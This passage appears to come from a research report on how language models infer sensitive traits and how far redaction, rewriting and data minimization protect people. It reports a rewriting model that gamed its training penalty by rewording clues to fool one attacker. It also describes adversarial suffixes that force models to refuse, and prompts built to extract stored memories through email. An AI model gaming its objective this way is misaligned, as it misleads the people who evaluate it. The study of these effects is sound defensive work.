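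Other clues, such as keeping kosher and observing Shabbat, came much closer to stating the trait. In one published example, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for a refrigerator "suitable for storing insulin". This did not count as direct disclosure because the word list for diabetes did not include insulin. The gap between the direct and inferred columns is therefore partly due to short word lists. A filter with a longer list could catch "insulin", but it could not reasonably block every request for an aisle seat.

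### Which changes reduced the leakage

Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason reduced direct statements of the trait much more than it reduced clues to it. With the ordinary prompt, direct disclosure fell from 18.1% at low reasoning effort to 4.9% at high effort, while inferential leakage, measured with one guess, fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. With the privacy prompt, inferential leakage stayed between 21% and 25%, with no steady improvement.

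Huang and colleagues also tried removing the trait's name from the records, which resembles deleting a sensitive column from a database. The tax record no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed the insulin and glucose monitors. With the privacy prompt and one guess, leakage fell only from 21.0% to 20.6%. It was 14.0% when the memory contained only statements such as "The person has type 1 diabetes." The researchers suggest that detailed records give the assistant more material to work into a reply.

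The paper proposes three safeguards but does not test them: having a second model rewrite replies before the assistant sends them, giving the assistant only the memories a task requires, and asking the user to approve a revealing request.

The leakage rates don't show how often real assistants expose real people. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait, whereas a user normally sends one. Three of the 30 memory statements concerned a single secret, which is probably more than in most people's records. The simulated recipient was also told to look for private traits, which a busy hotel coordinator might not think about. But a human colleague may know the user well and receive many such messages over the years.

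The study doesn't report how often the recipient's guesses were wrong, so its main figure is closer to recall than to precision. A coordinator who suspects diabetes whenever someone asks for a refrigerator will find some people with diabetes and wrongly suspect many others.

People can also disagree about what counts as necessary. Huang and colleagues counted a need as required only if the memory stated it explicitly. In the insulin example, the incoming message asked about special accommodations, and a traveler with diabetes might well want the assistant to mention the refrigerator. The request was reasonable, but its wording revealed more than the hotel needed to know.

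### What tool calls reveal

An assistant also sends information to the services it uses. To plan a trip, it might query a map, a flight search and a weather service. An assistant that repeatedly requests step-free routes gives the map company a clue about someone's health, even if the company cannot read the user's conversation with the assistant.

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an observer could infer about a user from an AI agent's tool calls and their results. They generated 1,000 synthetic profiles from population statistics for 26 countries. Each profile had 17 attributes, including income, religion, and physical and mental health conditions. For each profile, an agent carried out one task in each of four areas: travel, health, shopping and career learning. The 4,000 runs used real tools on 25 servers and produced 67,950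 calls. A model then guessed all 17 attributes from the record of each run.

It got 26.25% of them right, compared with 17.97% when it guessed without seeing any calls. Linking a person's four runs raised accuracy to 32.77%. This is some evidence for keeping sessions separate, so that one company cannot combine a user's shopping, travel and health data.

These averages include four identifiers: name, email address, phone number and government ID. The model recovered only 35 of 16,000 identifiers, partly because the researchers had kept them out of the task descriptions. For the other 13 attributes, it was right about 34% of the time from single runs, compared with at most 24% for guessing. It was right about religion half the time, though some of those answers would have been correct without the calls.

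Most of the evidence came from what the agent wrote in its requests. An observer who saw only which tools the agent used, and in what order, scored 14.53%, which was worse than guessing. Adding the contents of the requests raised the score to 27.71%. Minimization could therefore help, because a weather service needs the city and the date but not the reason for the trip. Duan and colleagues suggest making queries vaguer and exposing less content, but they have not tested these measures. The errands were also synthetic, written by a model that had seen each profile, so the results cannot show how revealing real people's errands would be.

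### What an assistant's choices reveal

An assistant that never states a secret may still reveal it if its decisions depend on it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider who can send ordinary requests to someone's agent but cannot see its memory. Suppose the outsider asks the agent to pick a restaurant, without mentioning diet, and it picks a vegetarian one. That could be chance, but if the agent also orders vegetarian food for a meeting, the user is more likely to be vegetarian.

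Li and colleagues automated this kind of comparison across requests and tested it on 16,323 interactions with each of three memory systems. They scored how well the inferred profile matched the information the agent had about the user. Their method achieved an F1 score of 0.619, while the best of seven existing methods scored 0.100. In a smaller test, using the text of the first reply alone gave a score of 0.003, so almost all of the evidence came from comparing several choices.

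The method also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests, it scored an average of 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the next best method. But the researchers tested only 20 facts per service, after confirming that the service still held them. Their examples from these services are mild preferences, such as an interest in travel photography, so the test provides little evidence about health or religion.

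Two defenses that checked each reply separately did not prevent the inference. After 16 follow-up requests, the method still recovered about 65% as much as it did without a defense in one case and 90% in the other. A third defense compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without information about the user, and withheld choices that revealed too much. This lowered the average score to 0.187 but made the agent worse at personalized tasks, since a restaurant chosen to suit a vegetarian can also reveal their diet.

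An AI assistant can leak a secret without giving a meaningful clue. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers could learn to recover short secret numbers from the harmless-looking output of several leading models.

### Can users control what an assistant remembers?

Keeping sensitive facts out of an assistant's memory is difficult when the assistant saves most facts unprompted, as Zaman and Hoque found ChatGPT does. In another set of donated ChatGPT memories, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 52% contained psychological information about the user. Accumulated memories can also make inference easier, a problem that *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examines.

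In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, including health conditions, finances and difficult life events, and gave them unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. They revealed these facts in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember them, then deleted the chat histories and checked what remained in memory.

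ChatGPT had stored 81% of the attributes and Claude 31%, with the others in between. When the researchers pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this" and asked for help with it, the share stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. A user who only wanted help with an email could add to the assistant's memory by accident.

The pages where users can view their saved memories were incomplete. Asking about specific attributes uncovered an additional 21% of the 83 attributes on average. Gemini and Copilot showed no saved memories in this test, although both could answer questions about the user. People cannot easily delete a fact if they don't know the assistant has it.

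The researchers then deleted both the chats and the saved memories and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still disclosed the correct attribute in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8% and Replika in 13.4%. The figures were 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini, though Gemini disclosed a few attributes in response to other prompts. The audit covered only two invented people and free accounts, and companies may have changed their systems since, but the results give users good reason not to rely on deleting their chats and memories.

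Jarin and colleagues also tested whether stored facts could reach an outsider by email. They tested only Gemini, because the other assistants did not send emails on their own. When prompts were designed to draw out stored information, Gemini disclosed the requested attribute 31.9% of the time. Over the whole test, it sent 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a miscarriage and an estrangement from family after coming out as gay.

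These were direct disclosures, so they do not measure what a recipient could have inferred from more careful emails. They were also far more common than in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the trait in at most 3.7% of cases. The studies differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Huang and colleagues used ordinary messages, while Jarin and colleagues deliberately tried to extract the information.

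## Does removing or blurring parts of the data stop the inference?

In their 2023 study of Reddit users, Staab and colleagues tested whether removing personal details from text stops a language model from inferring the writer's traits. They used Azure Language Service, a commercial Microsoft tool, to find places, addresses, organizations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money and references to people, including words such as "husband". They replaced everything it found with asterisks and gave the comments to GPT-4. The model still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86% without the removal.

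The tool and the model are old, but the results show which clues this kind of software misses. The drop in accuracy depended on how hard each fact was for human readers to find. The figures below cover location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Hardness | What finding the fact required | GPT-4 accuracy after removal | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading an explicit statement | 44% | 41 |
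| 2 | A straightforward step | 59% | 19 |
| 3 | Some additional reasoning | 64% | 14 |
| 4 | A web search | 53% | 32 |
| 5 | A web search and considerable effort | 62% | 8 |

The tool helped most with facts the writer had stated. It also helped at level 4, where the answer often depended on a name the tool could recognize, such as the name of a local event. The drop at level 5 is probably due to one fewer correct answer, since the percentages fit nine correct out of 13 before removal and eight after.

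The tool only recognizes words that name something, so it misses other clues, such as "hook turn". *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the invented example of a post about Belgian beer by a school principal in Cape Town. The tool masked "Belgian", "afternoon", "school" and "principal" but left "yebo", a Zulu word for yes that is common in South Africa, and GPT-4 still identified the writer's location as South Africa.

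Removing a stated fact doesn't hide it if the text also reveals it another way. Someone who writes that they are 25 now and were 9 when the first iPhone came out has revealed their age twice, because a reader can also calculate it from the iPhone's release date. If a redaction tool removes only one of these details, a reader can still work out the age, but a test that counts removed words would give the tool half credit.

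### Rewriting until the guess fails

Language models detect clues that the older software misses, so Staab and colleagues used one to find them. In their method, adversarial anonymization, one model guesses the writer's traits from the text and explains which words led to each guess. A second model receives the guesses and removes those words or makes them more general. The first model then guesses again from the new version, without seeing the old one. The process stops when the first model can no longer infer any of the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

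In the beer post, "yebo" became "indeed", "bottle stores" became "local stores", and a mention of coastal winds was removed. GPT-4 then guessed that the writer's location was the United States, Canada or Australia.

The researchers tested the method on 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labeled facts from the original text and 66.3% after the Microsoft tool had masked it. It inferred 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without the guesses, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds with them.

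The remaining 41.6% partly reflects luck and stereotypes. More than a quarter of the labels were for sex, and random guessing would get about half of those right. A model may also guess that someone writing about shades of lipstick is a woman, even after every mention of the writer's sex is removed, and hiding that clue would mean changing the topic.

The method hid precise locations much better than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still named the right country in 46%. Hiding the city makes re-identification harder, because knowing someone's city narrows the search far more than knowing their country.

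Fifty people rated samples of the results, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, while masked texts scored 0.38 and 0.47. But the rewritten texts' score for meaning fell with each round, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third.

### Does the protection hold against another model?

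Rewriting text so that one model can't infer personal traits from it may not stop a different model. Staab and colleagues checked this by having other models try to infer traits from text that GPT-4 had rewritten. For the first four rounds of rewriting, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model they used did about as well as GPT-4. After the fifth, testing with GPT-4 overstated the protection by about 4 percentage points, apparently because GPT-4 had focused on the clues it used for its own inferences. Tests with weaker models also overstated the protection.

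Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, found a more serious version of this problem while training a small model to rewrite text. When they penalized the model only for an attacker's correct guesses about a trait, it learned to keep the revealing clue and reword it just enough to mislead that attacker. A stronger attacker still recovered the trait. When they penalized the model for any confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong, it learned to delete the clue.

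Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's model is small enough to run on the writer's own device, so the writer does not have to send the original text to a large commercial model to hide personal traits. In the researchers' tests, it removed more private information than adversarial anonymization did with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. Small models do not always perform this well without special training. According to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), methods that keep rewriting after every successful guess are prone to "utility collapse" on smaller local models, where the text stops being useful.

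*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of guidance to the rewriting loop. Its method, TRACE, measures which words a model gives the most weight when it is about to guess a trait. TRACE also has the attacking model explain its reasoning, quoting the evidence for each step, so that the rewriting model can disrupt that reasoning. GPT-4o did all the rewriting in the results below.

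| Text | Attacker | Accuracy with no defense | After the 2024 method | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented comments | GPT-4o | 71% | 26% | 27% |
| Invented comments | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 26% | 24% |
| Invented forum threads | GPT-4o | 71% | 42% | 34% |
| Invented forum threads | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 44% | 35% |
| Real Reddit posts | GPT-4o | 79% | 41% | 30% |
| Real Reddit posts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 33% |

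The protection carried over well from GPT-4o to Gemini. But Gemini was no better than GPT-4o at inferring traits from the original text, so this did not test the protection against a stronger attacker. The results for real posts are also rough because, judging by the percentages, there were only about 70 labeled facts.

Protection varied by trait. In a test with an older Llama model as the attacker, TRACE reduced accuracy from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 79% to 53% for gender and from 51% to 41% for income. Yan and colleagues consider this a weakness of anonymization because an attacker can still record a gender for everyone. But at 53% accuracy, the answers are little better than coin flips, so they reveal almost nothing about any one person. An organization that trusted them would still mislabel nearly half of the people.

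A language model scored the rewritten texts for meaning, readability and invented details. It gave TRACE 81 to 87 points out of 100 and the earlier method 88 to 92. Both sets of scores may be too high. In one comment, a "bloke in Montreal" said he used to imagine himself in Sean Connery's James Bond roles. TRACE changed this to a person in a city who had enjoyed some famous movies. The rewrite lost the mention of Bond, but the test counted it as a success because the attacker now wrongly guessed that the writer was a woman.

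### Text that makes a model refuse

Yan and colleagues also tried a defense that adds a short string of characters to the end of a post and leaves the writer's words unchanged. Software searches for a string that makes a model start its answer with a refusal such as "I cannot". Adding the string cut accuracy from 54% to 2% for one Llama 2 model and from 57% to zero for a Llama 3.1 model. Combining the string with TRACE kept accuracy below 5% for every Llama and DeepSeek model in the main tests.

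This method leaves all the clues in the post, so it does not restrict the input. An attacker who suspects that a string has been added can remove it. When the researchers cut up to 64 characters from the end of each post, accuracy rose from 2% to 27% for the Llama 2 model but stayed below 1% for the Llama 3.1 model. When they had GPT-4o clean up odd-looking text first, the two models reached 24% and 34%, respectively.

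Finding a suitable string also requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. Yan and colleagues did not test the defense on GPT or Gemini because they had this access only for open-weight models. The defense does not reduce what a human reader can infer from the post.

### Removing as much of a table as possible

Tables are easier to minimize systematically than prose because they consist of separate entries. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned the legal rule into an optimization problem. Take a table with a row for each person and a column for each kind of information, and let B mark which entries an organization keeps. The organization should

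minimize K(B), subject to E(B) − E₀ ≤ α.

Here K(B) is the number of entries kept, E(B) is the error of a model trained only on those entries, and E₀ is the error of a model trained on the whole table. The organization chooses α, the extra error it will tolerate. The entries kept can differ from person to person, since a lender might need one applicant's medical history but not another's.

Finding the exact solution takes too long in practice, so the researchers compared several approximate methods. One dataset described 11,162 customers whom a bank had contacted in a telemarketing campaign. The best method kept under 19% of the entries and lost 2% accuracy in predicting how customers responded. At a 5% loss, it kept about 6% of the entries.

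There was also no single set of necessary data. When the researchers ran one method five times, removing three-quarters of the entries each time, any two of the resulting tables shared at most about 26% of their remaining entries. An organization could meet the same accuracy target with quite different sets of data, some of which would probably be more revealing than others.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether the smaller tables were more private, using two attacks. In a re-identification attack, someone who knows a person's details ranks the remaining records by how well they match those details. The attack scores 1 if the right record comes first, one-half if it comes second, and so on. In a reconstruction attack, someone fills in the missing entries using correlations learned from other people's data.

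Neither re-identification risk nor reconstruction risk fell in proportion to the amount of data removed. In a set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, where each pixel is a column, the re-identification score stayed close to 1 for most methods even after removing about 80% of the data. The mismatch was smaller in the bank's customer data. Reconstruction remained a significant risk in both datasets even at the highest levels of minimization.

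Dropping whole columns, as when a company deletes a field from its form, did not effectively reduce re-identification in either dataset. Dropping whole rows worked better, because people whose rows are removed can't be re-identified from the table. *SoK*, a survey of minimization methods by Staab and colleagues, calls this horizontal minimization. It lowers the risk across a population but does not protect the people whose records remain.

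The re-identification tests assumed an attacker with a complete copy of everyone's original record, which is more than an attacker would usually have. The reconstruction score is an average over all the columns, so it does not show how well anyone could infer a particular sensitive trait. The study is good evidence that reducing data does not improve privacy proportionately, but its results cannot be used to predict the risk to one person's health data.

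The mismatch arises because the optimization removes data the task does not need, regardless of what an attacker could do with the rest. Suppose the grocery loyalty program member's record lists 300 purchases, and the chain wants to predict which coupons she will use. Pregnancy changes what people buy, so the lotion, tea, magnesium and decaffeinated coffee may be among the most useful entries for that prediction. The chain could delete the other 296 purchases, report that it had cut her record by 99%, and still infer a 60% chance of pregnancy.

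Ganesh and colleagues reduced these risks by giving each column a privacy score and considering it alongside the column's usefulness to the task when deciding what to remove. They favored removing columns with many distinct values, such as phone numbers, to hinder re-identification, and columns that correlate strongly with others to hinder reconstruction. For the digits, a moderate weight on privacy cut the re-identification risk by more than half with no additional loss of accuracy. The gain against reconstruction was smaller, and doubling the weight worsened the tradeoff, though it was still better than ignoring privacy.

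### Asking only for what a decision needs

A company that has finished training its model still needs data about each new person it makes a decision about. Instead of requiring everyone to fill in the same form, it could ask for one fact at a time and stop when it has enough. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, give the example of a lender that already knows each applicant's job. It scores job, location and income from −1 to 1, and approves a loan if

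job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0.

An applicant with a job score of 1 gets the loan because no combination of other scores can bring the total below zero, so the lender does not need to ask anything else. For an applicant with a job score of −0.9, the total could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1, so the lender asks about location. If the location score is 1, even the highest income would leave the total at −0.9, and the lender can refuse the loan without learning the applicant's income.

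Tran and Fioretto's system selects the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the decision the most, and stops once the remaining answers are unlikely enough to change the decision. In their tests, it sometimes matched the accuracy of a model that used all of people's sensitive information while requiring them to reveal as little as 10% of it. In a bank dataset with seven sensitive fields, most people had to reveal fewer than two if the system allowed a small chance of error.

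This does reduce what people hand over and would limit the damage from a breach, but it protects less against inference. Tran and Fioretto measure "data leakage" as the share of sensitive fields that a person reveals unnecessarily, not by what someone could infer from the revealed fields. The system itself depends on such inferences. It estimates the missing fields from the known ones to choose its next question and, when it tolerates some error, to decide when to stop. A lender using it may not ask for an applicant's income partly because it can already guess the income closely enough.

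### Coarser values

Blurring is one form of what *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) calls vertical minimization. In the paper's version, an organization first uses a small number of detailed records to work out which distinctions its model needs. After that, it asks people only for broader categories, such as an age group. In one case, a model lost little accuracy when it received a broad age group and highest diploma instead of exact age, detailed educational status and citizenship.

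Organizations sometimes collect finer detail than they need. Staab and colleagues cite a €2.75 million fine against a tax agency that had used applicants' citizenship to look for fraud in childcare benefits. It later turned out that knowing whether an applicant was a resident would have worked just as well.

How much coarsening protects people depends on which values are grouped together. Suppose a medical test has four equally common results, and only patients with result 1 or 2 need medication. If a clinic groups the results as "1 or 2" and "3 or 4", its records still reveal who needs medication. Grouping them as "1 or 4" and "2 or 3" avoids this, because each group contains both kinds of patient. Both groupings discard the same amount of detail, so a standard measure of information loss scores them equally. Staab and colleagues therefore measure privacy by how well an attacker can recover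 the original values. They also designed a method that considers both privacy and accuracy when choosing groups, and it generally did better than the alternatives they tried.

The grocery chain could record "toiletries" for the lotion, "hot drinks" for the tea and coffee, and "vitamins and supplements" for the magnesium. Suppose pregnant members are no more likely than others to buy from the first two categories, and twice as likely to buy from the third. The estimated chance that the member is pregnant then falls from 60% to about 6%. Recording categories would hide very little if the chain put prenatal vitamins in one called "pregnancy and baby". The drawback of recording only "toiletries" is that the chain can no longer offer her a coupon for unscented lotion.

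Combining coarse values from different sources can also produce a more precise value. If one company records a customer's age as 20 to 30 and another records it as 25 to 35, anyone with both records knows that the customer is between 25 and 30.

### What has to be known in advance

Anyone who removes clues from data must decide which traits to hide. The experiments on text covered traits such as age, location and occupation, and Staab and colleagues left mental health and sexual preferences to later research. For tables, developers can use fair representation learning, which converts each record into a list of numbers that remains useful for a task but contains as little information as possible about a chosen trait. Training such a system normally requires examples labeled with the trait, so the grocery chain would need to find out which members were pregnant to hide their pregnancies. The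 converted records might still reveal a member's religion unless the chain also chose to hide it.

The task also has to be known. Ganesh and colleagues' method needs a measure of error to keep below a limit, and Tran and Fioretto's needs a single decision. A personal assistant that plans a trip one day and drafts a letter to a doctor the next has neither. Even when the task is fixed, hiding a trait reduces accuracy if the task depends on that trait, as choosing coupons may depend on whether a shopper is pregnant.

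Most of these methods also offer no guarantee against an attacker better than the one in the test. Staab and colleagues found no agreed way to measure the privacy that minimization provides, and no standard dataset for comparing methods. Some methods do come with guarantees, but often against a different attack. Under k-anonymity, for instance, each record shares its identifying details, such as age and postcode, with at least k − 1 others, so an attacker looking for one person's record can only narrow the search to a group of at least k. But if everyone in the group has the same diagnosis, the attacker still learns it. Differential privacy also does not guarantee that an attacker can't reconstruct someone's traits.

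The attackers in the text experiments saw only the text. An AI agent could also search for the writer's other accounts, or for pages other people have written about the writer, as the grocery chain's agent did when it found a race result and a staff notice.

Attackers also get better at inference after the text is published. When a stronger model appears, a company can remove or blur more of the data in the records it still holds, but someone who posted a rewritten comment in 2024 cannot change the copies other people have saved.

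## What does collecting and keeping less data still prevent?

A model usually infers less from ten messages than from a thousand, and data that nobody holds can't leak. But removing or blurring details in the data that is kept often leaves a model enough to infer a trait.

### Does a longer record reveal more?

How much each extra message reveals depends on the trait. Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3 infer each ChatGPT user's traits 20 times, starting with the first 5% of the user's history and adding another 5% each time.

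| Share of history the model read | Country correct | Gender correct | Age bracket correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always giving the most common answer) | 43% | 66% | 40% |
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

The first 5% of each user's history provided about two-thirds of the total improvement in accuracy for gender, but only two-fifths for country and just over a quarter for age. The model identified many users' countries only after reading more than that. But extra text sometimes made it less accurate. For Brazilians, accuracy fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it.

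Signs of poor mental health seem to build up slowly. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) tested how well a model could tell which of two users would seek help sooner. Random guessing would score 50%. The model's score rose steadily from 68% with each user's ten latest posts to 76% with their full history. Part of the gain may come from the number of posts, which was itself a strong predictor.

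*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern in the web traffic of AI agents working for simulated users. Three browsing sessions revealed 6 to 10 traits for most users, and seven sessions typically revealed 12 to 14. Personality estimates level off sooner. According to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), they become much more stable as the number of tweets rises from about 20 to 100, then improve slowly.

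*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) provides some counter-evidence. Its models did not get steadily better at predicting what would persuade a user as the number of records rose from 10 to 500. But a system that first turned the history into a profile of the user's values and beliefs did better, so the extra records may have contained useful evidence that the simpler method missed.

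These results suggest that cutting a long record by a fifth achieves little. Cutting it to a few weeks could hide traits that take time to show, such as a decline in mental health, but it probably wouldn't hide gender.

### An assistant's growing memory

An assistant's memory can also affect what its user says next. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, a language model played 300 people, each with 24 attributes from a real US census record, such as age, income, race, disability and health insurance. Each simulated person had 80 conversations with an assistant about everyday matters. The assistant summarized every conversation. After every fifth one, the researchers had it infer all 24 attributes from its summaries so far.

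The assistant wrote summaries in both versions but could read them during conversations in only one. With access to its summaries, it sometimes learned less in the early conversations, but it later learned more, and the gap generally kept growing. After 80 conversations, the average score across four models was 59% with access and 53% without. Both scores include easy guesses, such as that a person has health insurance, which most Americans do, so the difference is more informative than the scores themselves.

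Users revealed more when the assistant had memory, even though they wrote about an eighth fewer words. The researchers attribute this to a feedback loop. In one example, a user mentioned changing shifts. The assistant assumed this was true in a later conversation, and the user confirmed it and added a detail, which the assistant also recorded. Over a third of the assistant's replies mentioned something from an earlier conversation. When the researchers removed all mentions of certain attributes for ten conversations, users disclosed those attributes less often. The drop was about twice as large as the effect on each next message would predict.

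Refusing to answer did not reliably protect users. In runs where software blocked users from stating their attributes, the model correctly identified uninsured users 41% of the time after they declined to discuss insurance, compared with 27% when they did not decline. The model was also more likely to mislabel insured users as uninsured if they declined.

In a test with two models, when the assistant retrieved only the five most relevant summaries instead of reading them all, the share of attributes that could be inferred fell from 62% to 57% with one model and from 66% to 61% with the other. However, its replies also followed less well from earlier conversations.

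Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, so the researchers ran a small trial with eight people. They asked participants not to state eight attributes, including age and income. After 30 conversations, the model had inferred three to six of these attributes for each person. For seven participants, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute they did not remember stating.

### Data that nobody can steal, sell or demand

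Gravy Analytics, a US data broker, bought records of phones' movements and sold them to businesses and government agencies. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Gravy had unlawfully sold sensitive location data. Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Such data typically contains a position, a time and an advertising ID, a code that lets companies track a device over time.

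Gravy allegedly sold lists of people based on their health and religion, though the location data recorded neither. The company drew virtual boundaries around places and recorded which phones entered them. The places included breast cancer events, specific churches and Republican political events, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024).

In early January 2025, hackers announced that they had stolen Gravy's data. Biometric Update's *Breach exposes privacy risk from de-anonymization of location data* reports that they entered its cloud storage with a "misappropriated key". The hackers claimed to have ten terabytes. If so, the data would contain about 217 billion locations, as estimated by a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Privacy of millions worldwide compromised as huge data location broker got hacked*. CyberInsider's *Leaked Gravy Analytics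 Data Expose Scale of Location Tracking* describes an analysis of the sample they published, which contained ten million records with precise coordinates and phone identifiers, from more than 15,000 apps.

*These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker* (Sherman, 2025) found several pregnancy and period trackers on the leaked list of apps. Using a pregnancy app is sensitive information even without a location. The list does not prove that every app on it sold data to Gravy. Tinder and Grindr denied any relationship with the company, and advertising partners can pass on an app's data without its developer knowing.

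A longer location history makes both inference and re-identification easier. One visit to a cancer clinic is weak evidence of cancer, since the visitor may be a nurse or a courier, but a visit every three weeks for four months is much stronger evidence. Weekly visits to the same mosque or church suggest a person's religion. A phone's usual location at night can reveal a home address, which often leads to a name.

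About a month before the hackers' announcement, the FTC had proposed an order requiring Gravy to delete its historic location data, but the order was not yet final. Once the data is stolen, a rule about how Gravy may analyze it does not stop the thieves from analyzing it with an open-weight model on their own computers.

A company that goes bankrupt can also sell the data it has kept. Character.AI, a chatbot service, stored every conversation on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered those conversations for sale, including the chats of 2.1 million minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, 2026). They said Character.AI had promised never to sell the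 data (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026). In early December, the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and said it would not transfer data from users under 18. If Character.AI had routinely deleted old chats, it would have had far less to sell.

Courts can only make a company hand over data it has. Google's Location History feature once recorded users' positions every two minutes, and police used geofence warrants to ask which phones had been near a crime. Google received more than 11,000 of these warrants in 2020, according to Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*. Google has since moved much of this data onto users' phones by default.

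In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining such location records is a search under the Constitution, so police will normally need a valid warrant, but they can still get the data with one. Google's change prevents more, because a warrant for the data on its servers will no longer produce these records, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. But many other apps still collect people's locations.

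### Old records and stronger models

Deleting data also protects people from inferences by future models. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* tested two stronger models on the same records from the 80 conversations. For the assistants with memory, the average share of attributes inferred rose from 59% to 66% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65% with Kimi K3. The stronger models also had more opportunity to reason before answering, which may explain part of the gain.

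*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were generally better at inferring traits than smaller models in the same family, although one mid-sized Llama 2 model did substantially worse than several smaller models. Because of this general trend, organizations have reason to consider what future models might infer from an old record, as well as what today's models can.

Suppose the grocery chain keeps a member's 2026 purchases until 2036. Its 2026 model uses only the unscented lotion and the magnesium supplement as clues, and estimates a 27% chance that she is pregnant. In 2036, a better model also uses the ginger tea and decaffeinated coffee, and estimates a 60% chance that she was pregnant in 2026, the highest estimate those four purchases can support.

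Ten years of purchase records contain much more evidence than a short history does. If a shopper's purchases suggested she was pregnant and she started buying newborn diapers seven months later, she very probably was. If she never bought any, she may not have been pregnant, or she may have lost or ended the pregnancy. Many people would consider a miscarriage or abortion more sensitive than the pregnancy itself. Models may also gain background knowledge that lets them infer more from old records. If researchers discover in 2033 that a certain change in diet often comes before a disease, old purchase records will become medical evidence.

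If the chain had deleted its itemized purchase records after 90 days, without selling copies first, the 2036 model would have none of this evidence, however capable it was.

Some data also becomes less useful as it gets older. Knowing that a woman was pregnant in 2026 won't help a retailer sell her diapers in 2036. The case for deletion is strongest for data about lasting traits, such as an inherited illness, and about past events that could still harm someone. Laws can change while a company keeps the data. Sherman points out that using a pregnancy app for two months and then stopping could suggest an abortion, which some US states have since made a crime.

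### Where collecting less does not help

A person can limit her own data and still be exposed by someone else's. If she turns off location tracking but her partner does not, his phone may record their trips to a maternity clinic. Location records can also show whose phones travel together. Organizations that each hold only the data they need can still expose someone by combining it.

Collecting less cannot remove information that is already public, so deleting the grocery chain's entire database would not affect inferences drawn from what people have posted publicly. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 attributes per person from selected users' Reddit activity. Two researchers judged that 85% of its least confident inferences were correct, as were all of those in its two highest confidence groups.

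Minimization is also hard when a service needs a lot of data to work well. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* compared several ways to protect users of an assistant with memory. The figures below are averages for two models, with quality rated from 1 to 5. Continuity measures how well replies followed on from earlier conversations.

| Setting | Attributes inferred | Helpfulness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
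| Memory with no safeguard | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Anonymizing users' messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymizing summaries before storage | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| No memory during conversations | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Anonymizing messages protected users most, but removed nearly all of the continuity that memory added. Telling the assistant not to mention personal attributes unless the user did so first preserved most of that benefit. However, the instruction does not restrict the input, and someone who stole the stored summaries could still infer about half of the attributes.

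Some services need detailed data only briefly. A map app needs a driver's exact position during a trip, but it can give directions without keeping a ten-year record of where the driver went. By contrast, a hospital may need to keep a patient's scans for years so that a doctor can compare them with a new one to see whether a tumor has grown.

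## How does European law treat data that only implies something sensitive?

Even when an organization has a good reason to keep data, the law can limit what it does with that data. Article 9 of the GDPR does this for sensitive traits. Whether it protects a shopper whose groceries suggest she is pregnant depends largely on how courts interpret the word "reveal".
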